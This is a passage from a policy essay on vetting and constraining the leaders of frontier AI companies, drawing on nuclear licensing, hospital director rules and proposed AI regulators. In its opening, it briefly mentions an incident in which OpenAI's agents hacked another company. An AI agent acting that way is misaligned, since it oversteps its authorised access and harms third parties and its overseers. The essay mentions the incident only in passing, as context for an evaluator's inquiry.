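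The researchers dispute this, saying they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Wang said she opened an executive's email by accident, because of a technical error by OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

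These details come from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary that sides with the researchers. Its three authors help AI whistleblowers or have worked at a frontier developer. According to the commentary, OpenAI's president had signed an accord with the White House two days before the dismissals, promising among other things to work with an outside evaluator. The timing is awkward for OpenAI but proves little about its motives. Sharing information with an evaluator can be part of a researcher's job and still break a rule about how to share it. Without seeing the messages and the rules, an outsider can't tell which side is right.

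Vetting could make such a dispute much more damaging. If AI engineers needed official approval, a dismissal for breach of trust would count as adverse information. If legislators also copied the British rule that former employers must disclose serious misconduct to a new employer, a single company's accusation could keep a researcher out of every frontier developer, and the company's remaining employees would know that.

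That would also weaken the vetting of leaders. The people most likely to know whether a chief executive lied about a safety test are the engineers who ran it. If the chief executive's security team can report those engineers as untrustworthy, the regulator may lose its best witnesses before it learns of the test. One answer is to have someone outside the company decide whether an employee's alleged breach counts against them, and to rule that disclosures to a regulator or an authorised evaluator never do.

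### Remedies and how officials get round them

The table compares five common protections. The last column matters most because people who intend to abuse a process will look for its weakest point.

| Remedy | Protection for a critic | Protection against favouritism | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Critic can object to a reason that is not on the list | Outsiders can compare the decision with the list | Cite a listed fault and act for another reason |
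| Independent adjudicators with fixed terms | They can refuse to punish someone and keep their jobs | They can refuse to approve someone and keep their jobs | Appoint allies, or leave the posts empty |
| Written reasons | Critic has something specific to challenge | Useful if the public can read them | Classify them, or give assurances by telephone |
| Court review | Strong if judges examine the motive | Very little, since few people can sue over an approval | Invoke national security |
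| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can reveal an improper order | Staff can reveal evidence that officials ignored | Accuse them of mishandling information |

Oppenheimer's case shows why independence matters more than most of the other items. He had written charges, lawyers, a hearing and written reasons, but his opponent helped choose the people who judged him. Drawing each panel by lot from a standing list would have prevented that, and it would take very little money or effort.

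There are good arguments against making adjudicators independent. Voters can remove a president who clears the wrong person, but not an adjudicator with a seven-year term. Intelligence agencies may share less with a body outside the executive. Independent adjudicators could also come to depend on the industry, particularly if they hope to work in it afterwards. Banning them from taking jobs with the companies for some years would reduce that risk, but it would also put off some of the few people who understand the technology. In the United States, a fixed term may not protect adjudicators from dismissal, because the Trump administration has argued in court that a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

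Court review mostly protects people whom officials reject. The law firms could sue because the orders harmed them directly. If officials wrongly approve a founder, the general public is at risk, and American courts usually refuse to hear people whose injury is the same as everyone else's. Senators questioned Huang in public, but legislators will rarely do that with a less famous executive, and they also favour some executives over others.

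Favouritism therefore needs its own remedies. When the vetting body approves someone despite a known concern, it should publish its reasons, as it would for a refusal. An outside inspector could reopen a sample of approvals each year. Adjudicators could also be required to log every contact with a politician, company or lobbyist about a pending case. In the Nvidia case, a log would have recorded which officials spoke to which directors and what they said, without revealing any intelligence.

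### The American testing centre as a test

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, might seem suited to some of this work. It tests only frontier AI models, not the people who control them, yet it has still had trouble staying independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others argue that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money. It needs the money, since its yearly budget is $10 million and its British counterpart's is about eight times as large.

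In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. A fixed term would have helped in that case, but it would not have stopped his successor from resigning after a few months. It also would not have forced anyone to fill the post, which the head of the centre's parent institute now covers. A law could let a career official take over automatically, with full powers, whenever the post is empty.

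The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre was not required to report publicly on each test by a set date, so nobody could point to a missed deadline. A vetting body with a legal duty to publish its reasons would at least be breaking the law if it stopped publishing them.

The formal remedies do not easily deal with an informal request. Published criteria do not mention it, a court has no decision to review, and an adjudicator with years left to serve may still have a reason to comply, such as wanting a bigger budget. The public learned of this request because two people spoke to a reporter anonymously, to protect former colleagues who still worked there. A duty to log contacts would help only if those colleagues could safely report a call missing from the log.

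## What a regime for AI leaders could look like, and the case against it

Legislators who wanted to vet the leaders of AI companies would have to adapt methods that other industries developed for other dangers. Banks and the security services use such vetting, and it has also been tried in nuclear power and hospitals. American nuclear regulators have judged whether power companies are honest enough to run a reactor, and could keep a plant shut until they were satisfied. English hospitals have had to judge whether their directors are fit and proper, but inspectors had no power to remove directors, and the test failed.

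### Character as a condition of a nuclear licence

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The other, Unit 1, was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept Unit 1 shut for more than six years because of doubts about its owner's ability to run it, rather than about the reactor itself.

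Officials found more problems with the owner's record the longer they examined it. An operator alleged that colleagues had falsified leak tests at the damaged reactor before the accident. The operating company, Metropolitan Edison, later pleaded guilty to one criminal count connected with his allegations and did not contest six others. Some operators also cheated in their licensing exams. A licensing board found the management competent in 1981, but the NRC's staff said in 1984 that they would probably have judged the company unfit at the time if they had known about its conduct.

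In the order that allowed a restart, the NRC (1985) defined character as candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow the regulator's requirements and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. It considered only behaviour rationally connected to running the plant safely, and looked for patterns rather than single acts. This definition would need few changes for AI. It leaves out divorces and debts, and covers the safety commitments that a bank regulator's test mostly ignores.

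The company passed largely by changing its people. A new operating company, GPU Nuclear, took over the plant, and eight of its twelve most senior employees had joined the group after the accident. It moved its president to non-nuclear work and appointed three outside directors, who got their own staff and had to publish reports on safety. The NRC made the arrangement with the outside directors a condition of operating. It also barred the people who had operated or managed the damaged reactor, except two named employees, from responsible jobs at Unit 1 without its approval.

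The commissioners voted four to one for the restart while two questions about management were still open. One concerned the accuracy of a message about the accident that the parent company's president had sent to a congressman. The majority thought neither question was serious enough to keep the reactor shut. They were also bound by a legal rule that lets the NRC close a plant before holding a hearing but requires it to lift the closure once the company has adequately resolved the concerns behind it. Such a rule would suit an AI regulator because it makes it harder for officials to turn an emergency measure into a permanent one.

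The construction of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor nuclear plant, raised the question of how much credit a company should get for reforming. Over about six years, inspectors sent the lead company, Houston Lighting and Power, more than forty notices that it had broken rules or voluntary commitments. A special investigation then confirmed that quality inspectors had been harassed and intimidated. The company paid a $100,000 penalty and replaced its main contractor. A citizens' group argued that the company's past conduct was reason enough to deny it the operating licence.

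An appeal board of the NRC (1985) disagreed. It approved a test based on the company's compliance with the rules, its response to violations and its candour, and held that officials should take reforms into account. It also accepted that a deliberate lack of candour might defeat an application whatever the company had done since. Regulators deciding whether to grant a licence have to predict the company's conduct, and they rely on what the company tells them. The licensing board eventually found the company's character and competence adequate (NRC, 1986).

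The same principle applies when control of a plant changes hands. A licensing board of the NRC (1993) held that a licence may pass only to a company with the necessary character and competence. It agreed to hear a claim that an operator had let others take control of its plant without written approval. It also let someone who lived 35 miles from the plant for seven days a month take part in the case, because unfit management could have consequences far beyond the site. American courts would rarely hear a member of the public who objected to the approval of an AI founder. Nuclear law lets people who live near a plant object, but there is no equivalent group for an AI model, so legislators would have to name organisations that could object on the public's behalf.

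Both cases show the value of a licence, but neither proves that judging character made the plants safer, since nobody can know how they would have run under managers the NRC had turned down. In both cases the companies' owners could replace the managers, whereas a founder with most of the votes at an AI company would have to agree to her own replacement.

### Why England's test for hospital directors failed

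After an inquiry into very poor care at a hospital in Mid Staffordshire, the British government promised a stronger test for directors of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. It said the Care Quality Commission, which inspects the trusts, would be able to bar unfit people. The rule that took effect in November 2014 did not give the commission that power. Each trust had to decide whether its directors were fit and proper, and the commission could check only how the trust had reached its decision.

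*A review of the Fit and Proper Person Test* (Kark and Russell, 2019) found that few people thought well of the test. NHS trusts checked carefully for bankruptcies and criminal convictions, but they checked whether directors could do the job much less carefully or not at all. Directors who had left after misconduct could get another post with a bland reference, sometimes because a settlement barred their old employer from saying more. Nobody kept a central list of directors, although there were fewer than 3,000 across the 229 trusts. Some trusts also misused the test by digging up old complaints about people they wanted to discipline.

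An AI regulator could fix several of these faults with little effort. It could keep a register of the few hundred people who control frontier AI companies, and a law could void any settlement that stops a company from answering the regulator's questions. The main fault would take more effort to fix, because someone has to examine the person as well as the paperwork. The regime would repeat the English mistake if a founder's own board made the decision and an inspector checked only that the forms were complete.

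Kark and Russell proposed a small council that would step in only for serious misconduct and could bar a hospital director after a fair hearing. They did not recommend a full regulator of directors because they feared that trusts would feel less responsible for their own appointments if an outside body approved them. They also worried about a shortage of candidates: 37 per cent of the trusts in one survey had an executive post vacant, and chief executives lasted less than three years on average.

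The Health Secretary accepted their proposals for standards of competence, a database and mandatory references, according to NHS England's *Appendix 1*. The government did not adopt the proposed council. Kark (2024), in *Witness Statement of Tom Kark KC*, told a later inquiry that there was still no organisation that could disqualify a hospital trust director. Doctors and nurses on a board could lose their professional registration for serious misconduct, but managers on the same board faced no similar sanction.

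### What the AI companies have proposed

The best-known plan for an American regulator is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Industry would pay for most of it, and its board would include independent experts. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

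Hassabis's plan mentions individuals only once, where it says companies would be "encouraged" to adopt good practices, including "vetting key personnel". He does not say who counts as key, and the companies would do the vetting, so a chief executive's subordinates might have to judge their own boss. He doesn't propose that anyone approve a company's leaders or owners. This gap is notable because he based the plan on FINRA. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) points out that FINRA licenses people who work in the securities business. FINRA also keeps many people with serious offences out of the business.

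Other companies' plans also focus on models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for yearly outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and defences against insiders who might steal weights. Government testers would examine the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model if the testers missed their deadline.

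The White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal within days of Hassabis's essay, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare an industry-funded testing body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA limits this problem by giving members of the public more board seats than industry, though critics worry that the public members develop conflicts of interest too.

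The conflict of interest would be worse if the body judged people instead of models. Another laboratory can repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but whether a founder is honest is a matter of judgement. The companies funding the body would profit if it judged a rival's founder harshly.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every company's models would become a prime target for spies. Files on the private lives and finances of AI leaders would make it even more attractive. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

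### Three designs

Legislators could build a regime for AI leaders in at least three ways. They could extend security clearances, copy British banking regulation, or combine a short list of disqualifying events with a duty to be truthful to the regulator. The table fills in details that no government has yet proposed for AI.

| | Clearance-style vetting | Financial-style approval | Narrow rule and duty of candour |
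|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Company takes classified work, or the government classifies its weights | Person takes a listed job or reaches 10% of the votes; current leaders must also apply | A listed event, or a false answer to the regulator |
| Test | No doubt about the person under the thirteen security guidelines | Honesty, competence and conflicts of interest, with a record of keeping safety commitments | Whether the event happened, or whether the person knowingly or recklessly misled officials |
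| Decision-maker | Government adjudicators, under the president | Independent panel, with an appeal to a tribunal | Court or tribunal, on evidence from the regulator |
| Sanction | No access to secrets, and loss of government work | Refusal, conditions or a ban from the industry | Ban for a fixed period |

Clearance-style vetting could start soonest, because the investigators and criteria already exist. A founder could avoid it by turning down government work, unless the government classified the model's weights. In that case almost the whole company would need clearances, which generally require American citizenship, and many leading researchers would have to leave. The president would also gain great power over the companies.

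The model used in financial regulation covers the most people and the widest range of failings, but it is expensive and depends on officials being willing to reject famous candidates. An AI version could borrow the NRC's definition of character, so that officials would ask about safety tests before bankruptcies.

The narrow design resembles the council that Kark and Russell wanted for hospitals. Its list might contain convictions for fraud or perjury, bans by other regulators, and findings that a person had misled an authority about AI safety. Since almost no AI leader has anything on that list, the regulator would rely mainly on the duty of candour. It would ask the chief executive in writing which safety tests the company had cut short and who had objected to the release. The chief executive would have to sign the answers and, if any turned out to be wrong, correct them within days. Unlike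 the state laws against false statements, this duty would put a person's career at risk as well as the company's money.

Four invented people show how the designs would differ in practice.

| Person | Clearance-style vetting | Financial-style approval | Narrow rule and duty of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with an honest record and close ties to a foreign state fund | Conditions, or refusal if doubts remain | Probably approved, after disclosing the conflict | No effect |
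| Chief executive whose signed answer about a safety test was knowingly false, as the logs prove | Refused, if the company needs a clearance | Banned after a hearing | Banned after a hearing |
| Founder whom several ex-colleagues accuse of deceiving the board, with no documents | Could be refused on doubt alone | Could be refused a new post; hard to ban | Stays, but has to answer signed questions |
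| Honest chief executive who doesn't understand the company's security | Probably cleared | Should be refused or sent for training | No effect |

Only the narrow design would leave the accused founder in office with no official judgement of her character. That is its main weakness if the accusations are true, but otherwise its main strength. The narrow design also produces better evidence over time. Suppose the founder gives signed answers to forty questions over three years, and investigators check ten of them, chosen at random, against the company's records. If four of the forty answers were lies, the investigators would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking twenty would raise that to about 95 per cent.

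### When the unfit person owns the company

A bank can dismiss an unfit chief executive and hire another. That is harder at an AI company where the unfit person holds most of the shareholder votes, because she can replace the directors. A regulator would need sanctions that keep her out of decisions about dangerous models without taking more of her property than necessary.

The mildest sanction is a condition, such as requiring a second signature for every transfer of model weights or a safety committee of outside directors, as at Three Mile Island. Recusal goes further by removing the person from certain decisions. A founder whose family has invested in a chip supplier could stay out of contracts with it and still run the rest of the company. If she were recused from all decisions about releases and weights, she would have little of her job left beyond the title.

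Excluding even one person from a vote could unexpectedly hand the decision to investors whom nobody had vetted. At Anthropic, seven co-founders jointly cast just over half the votes on most matters. If a regulator excluded one of them, the other six could split evenly, and their votes would then follow those of the public shareholders.

American rules for defence contractors with foreign owners provide a model for stronger measures. Under a voting trust, the owner transfers the shares to trustees, who are American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps the shares but gives the voting rights to people who meet the same requirements. The trustees or proxy holders run the company largely independently, while the owner keeps the profits and a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling, merging or dissolving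 the business. The company must also control and record its contacts with the owner.

These agreements would transfer quite well to a founder who has already left management, but less well to one whom the staff admire. A contractor's engineers often have no relationship with the foreign parent company, whereas a founder may have hired the people who now report to the trustees and can call them after hours. The veto would also need to change, because a founder who could block any merger could block one that would dilute her control.

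Some founders' power comes from shares with extra votes, which a regulator could convert into ordinary ones. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while the others carry one. She has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 per cent. After conversion she has 10 per cent of the votes and the same share of the profits as before. Investors might pay more for the shares after conversion, so it could cost her less than a forced sale.

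Governments sometimes force owners to sell. American officials worried about users' data made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr, which went for about $600 million in 2020. British financial regulators can suspend the voting rights of someone who acquired shares without approval, and can ask a court to order a sale. A fifth of a company worth $500 billion would be much harder to sell. Few buyers could afford it, and most of those are rival technology companies or foreign governments' investment funds, which the regulator might consider a greater risk than the founder.

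Removal from office, the last step, can fail if the person keeps giving orders informally. British company law partly addresses this through the concept of a "shadow director", someone whose instructions the directors usually follow. A court can disqualify a shadow director, and a disqualified person who takes part in managing a company, even indirectly, commits a crime. It would still be difficult to prove that a friendly conversation was an instruction.

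### Whether a removal would last

Recent boardroom history is discouraging because chief executives who leave can quickly return. OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman within days after nearly all its staff demanded it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and the directors reinstated him less than two weeks later with help from the White House. A regulator might hold out longer than a board, since staff and investors cannot replace its members. But politicians control its budget, and customers would complain if their AI service got worse the week after an order.

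The NRC kept the reactor at Three Mile Island shut for six years, partly because it was already off and would stay off until the agency acted. If a regulator fails to act on an AI company, the founder stays in charge and the models keep running. A regulator could gain some of the NRC's advantage by making approval expire unless the leader renews it every few years. Delay would then no longer help a leader who had left questions unanswered.

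The threat of a mass departure also depends on where staff can go. OpenAI's staff could threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire him. Banning a removed leader from every frontier AI developer in the country would remove that option, though staff could still found a company abroad or stop working. Staff might also be calmer if the company had a deputy whom the regulator had already approved. Without a successor ready, the company looks leaderless, and investors will push for the only experienced candidate.

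Ministers are harder to resist. A government may want a particular founder back because the company supplies its army or because the founder is a friend, and it may be right that the country needs the company. A law could let a minister overrule the regulator only by signing a public order that gives reasons and expires after six months unless the legislature confirms it. A determined government with a large majority could still get its way, but privately phoning the regulator would no longer be the easiest way to do it.

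If none of these protections seems likely to hold, the regulator should probably prefer a modest sanction it can enforce. Once staff and investors have forced the regulator to reverse one ban, the next founder has little reason to fear another. A more modest sanction, such as requiring two signatures on every transfer of model weights, would be unlikely to provoke protests.

### The case for limiting power instead

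People who share every fear about AI leaders can still think vetting is the wrong response. If a chief executive can release a dangerous model or secretly send its weights to an ally, the problem may be that any one person has the power to do so. People change after they take office, and they face temptations unlike any in their past. A founder who honestly passed every test at 30 might by 45 control something more powerful than most governments. On this view, nobody is fit to hold such a position, and certifying someone as fit makes the position look legitimate when it shouldn't exist.

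By the same reasoning, constitutions divide power among people who have reasons to watch one another, rather than relying mainly on finding virtuous presidents. An AI company could do the same with outside auditors, shared control of the model weights, a board that the chief executive cannot dismiss, and a direct channel from staff to the regulator.

A company can enforce shared control partly by technical means. For example, it can encrypt the weights and split the key among five people so that any three can unlock them. A chief executive who held one share would need two accomplices to make a secret copy, and any honest keyholder they approached could raise the alarm. But servers must decrypt a model to run it, and their administrators might copy it then. Preventing that takes secure hardware and limits on how much data can leave the building, neither of which depends on judging anyone's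 character.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts interview a company's staff and examine its internal models, its records of safety decisions and how it divides its computing power. Auditors would cover models that the company uses only internally, and would withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it changed. This would catch some dishonesty without requiring auditors to judge who is dishonest. If a chief executive tells the public that every model passed its tests when one failed, the auditor can report the failure whether the executive lied or made a mistake.

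As a hypothetical example of how much a good check could help, suppose that five companies each have a leader with a 1 per cent chance per year of seriously abusing their power if nothing prevents it.

| Safeguard | Chance of abuse per company per year | Chance of at least one case in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 39% |
| Vetting that halves the risk | 0.5% | 22% |
| Checks that stop nine abuses in ten | 0.1% | 5% |
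| Both | 0.05% | 2.5% |

Even if vetting halved the risk, a better result than any in the research on integrity tests, it would leave more than four times as much risk as the checks would. If legislators had time and political support for only one reform, the checks would be the better choice on these numbers.

Vetting could also weaken the checks on leaders. Directors may ask fewer questions of a chief executive whom the government has declared trustworthy. Kark and Russell had a similar worry about hospital boards, and the financial regulator's approval of Paul Flowers did not save the Co-operative Bank. Official approval also protects a dishonest leader from suspicion, because an engineer who doubts the chief executive's honesty has to contradict the government.

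Established companies would find the process easier than newcomers would. They have lawyers, compliance departments and leaders whom officials already know. If approval took a year, Google could let a candidate wait, while a start-up with eighteen months of cash might not survive. A lenient transition for current leaders, like the one British bankers got in 2016, would add to the advantage. Hassabis writes that official designation as a frontier company would carry "significant prestige", which would attract customers to the companies that already had it.

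Some talented people would go elsewhere. A founder who dreads having investigators question her former husband can start a company in Abu Dhabi or Singapore, where the American regulator would have no power over her and know less about her work. Hospital vacancies are imperfect evidence that founders would leave, because running a struggling hospital trust is stressful and insecure, while running an AI company can bring billions. Even so, the country would lose more if one exceptional founder left than if several seats on a hospital board stayed empty. A rule that covered every company selling AI in the United States would reduce the incentive to move, though foreign governments might refuse to let American officials investigate their citizens.

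### Structures and the people who run them

These arguments assume that the checks work as designed. The estimate that they stop nine abuses in ten assumes that directors read the reports, auditors get the real files and keyholders refuse improper requests. If the chief executive can choose or frighten those people, the checks might stop only five in ten. The chance of at least one case in ten years would then be 22 per cent, the same as for vetting alone.

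In each of the nuclear cases, a check existed on paper but somebody inside the organisation weakened it. Houston Lighting and Power had the quality inspectors the rules required, but they faced intimidation at work. Three Mile Island had tests for leaks, but the company was still convicted over them. During the cleanup, an engineer, Richard Parks, complained that managers were ignoring safety procedures. The NRC's staff concluded that he had suffered discrimination, and the commission later listed his harassment among GPU Nuclear's failings.

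Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for auditing AI companies. Only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and they say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for the industry, and the second for the leading companies in the near term. At both levels, auditors still have to take some of what the company tells them on trust. A dishonest chief executive can therefore do more harm under today's audits than under the higher levels, so the case for checking that person's honesty is stronger until those levels are feasible.

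Defenders of structural limits can answer that a good structure works even if some people in it are dishonest, as long as those people can't pick all the others. Three keyholders appointed by the chief executive give little protection, but a group whose members are chosen separately by the staff, the outside directors and the regulator is much harder to corrupt. A company can also design some checks to fail safely, so that the weights stay where they are if the keyholders disagree.

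That answer makes appointing the guardians the most important decision in the system, and somebody has to judge whether they are suitable. GPU promised that its new outside directors would have "meaningful credentials and demonstrated independence", but it chose them itself. An AI regulator could insist on approving such people, starting with the keyholders, the head of the safety committee and the lead auditor. They would be easier to vet than a founder because they do not own the company, rejecting them would not affect the share price, and the regulator could usually find someone else.
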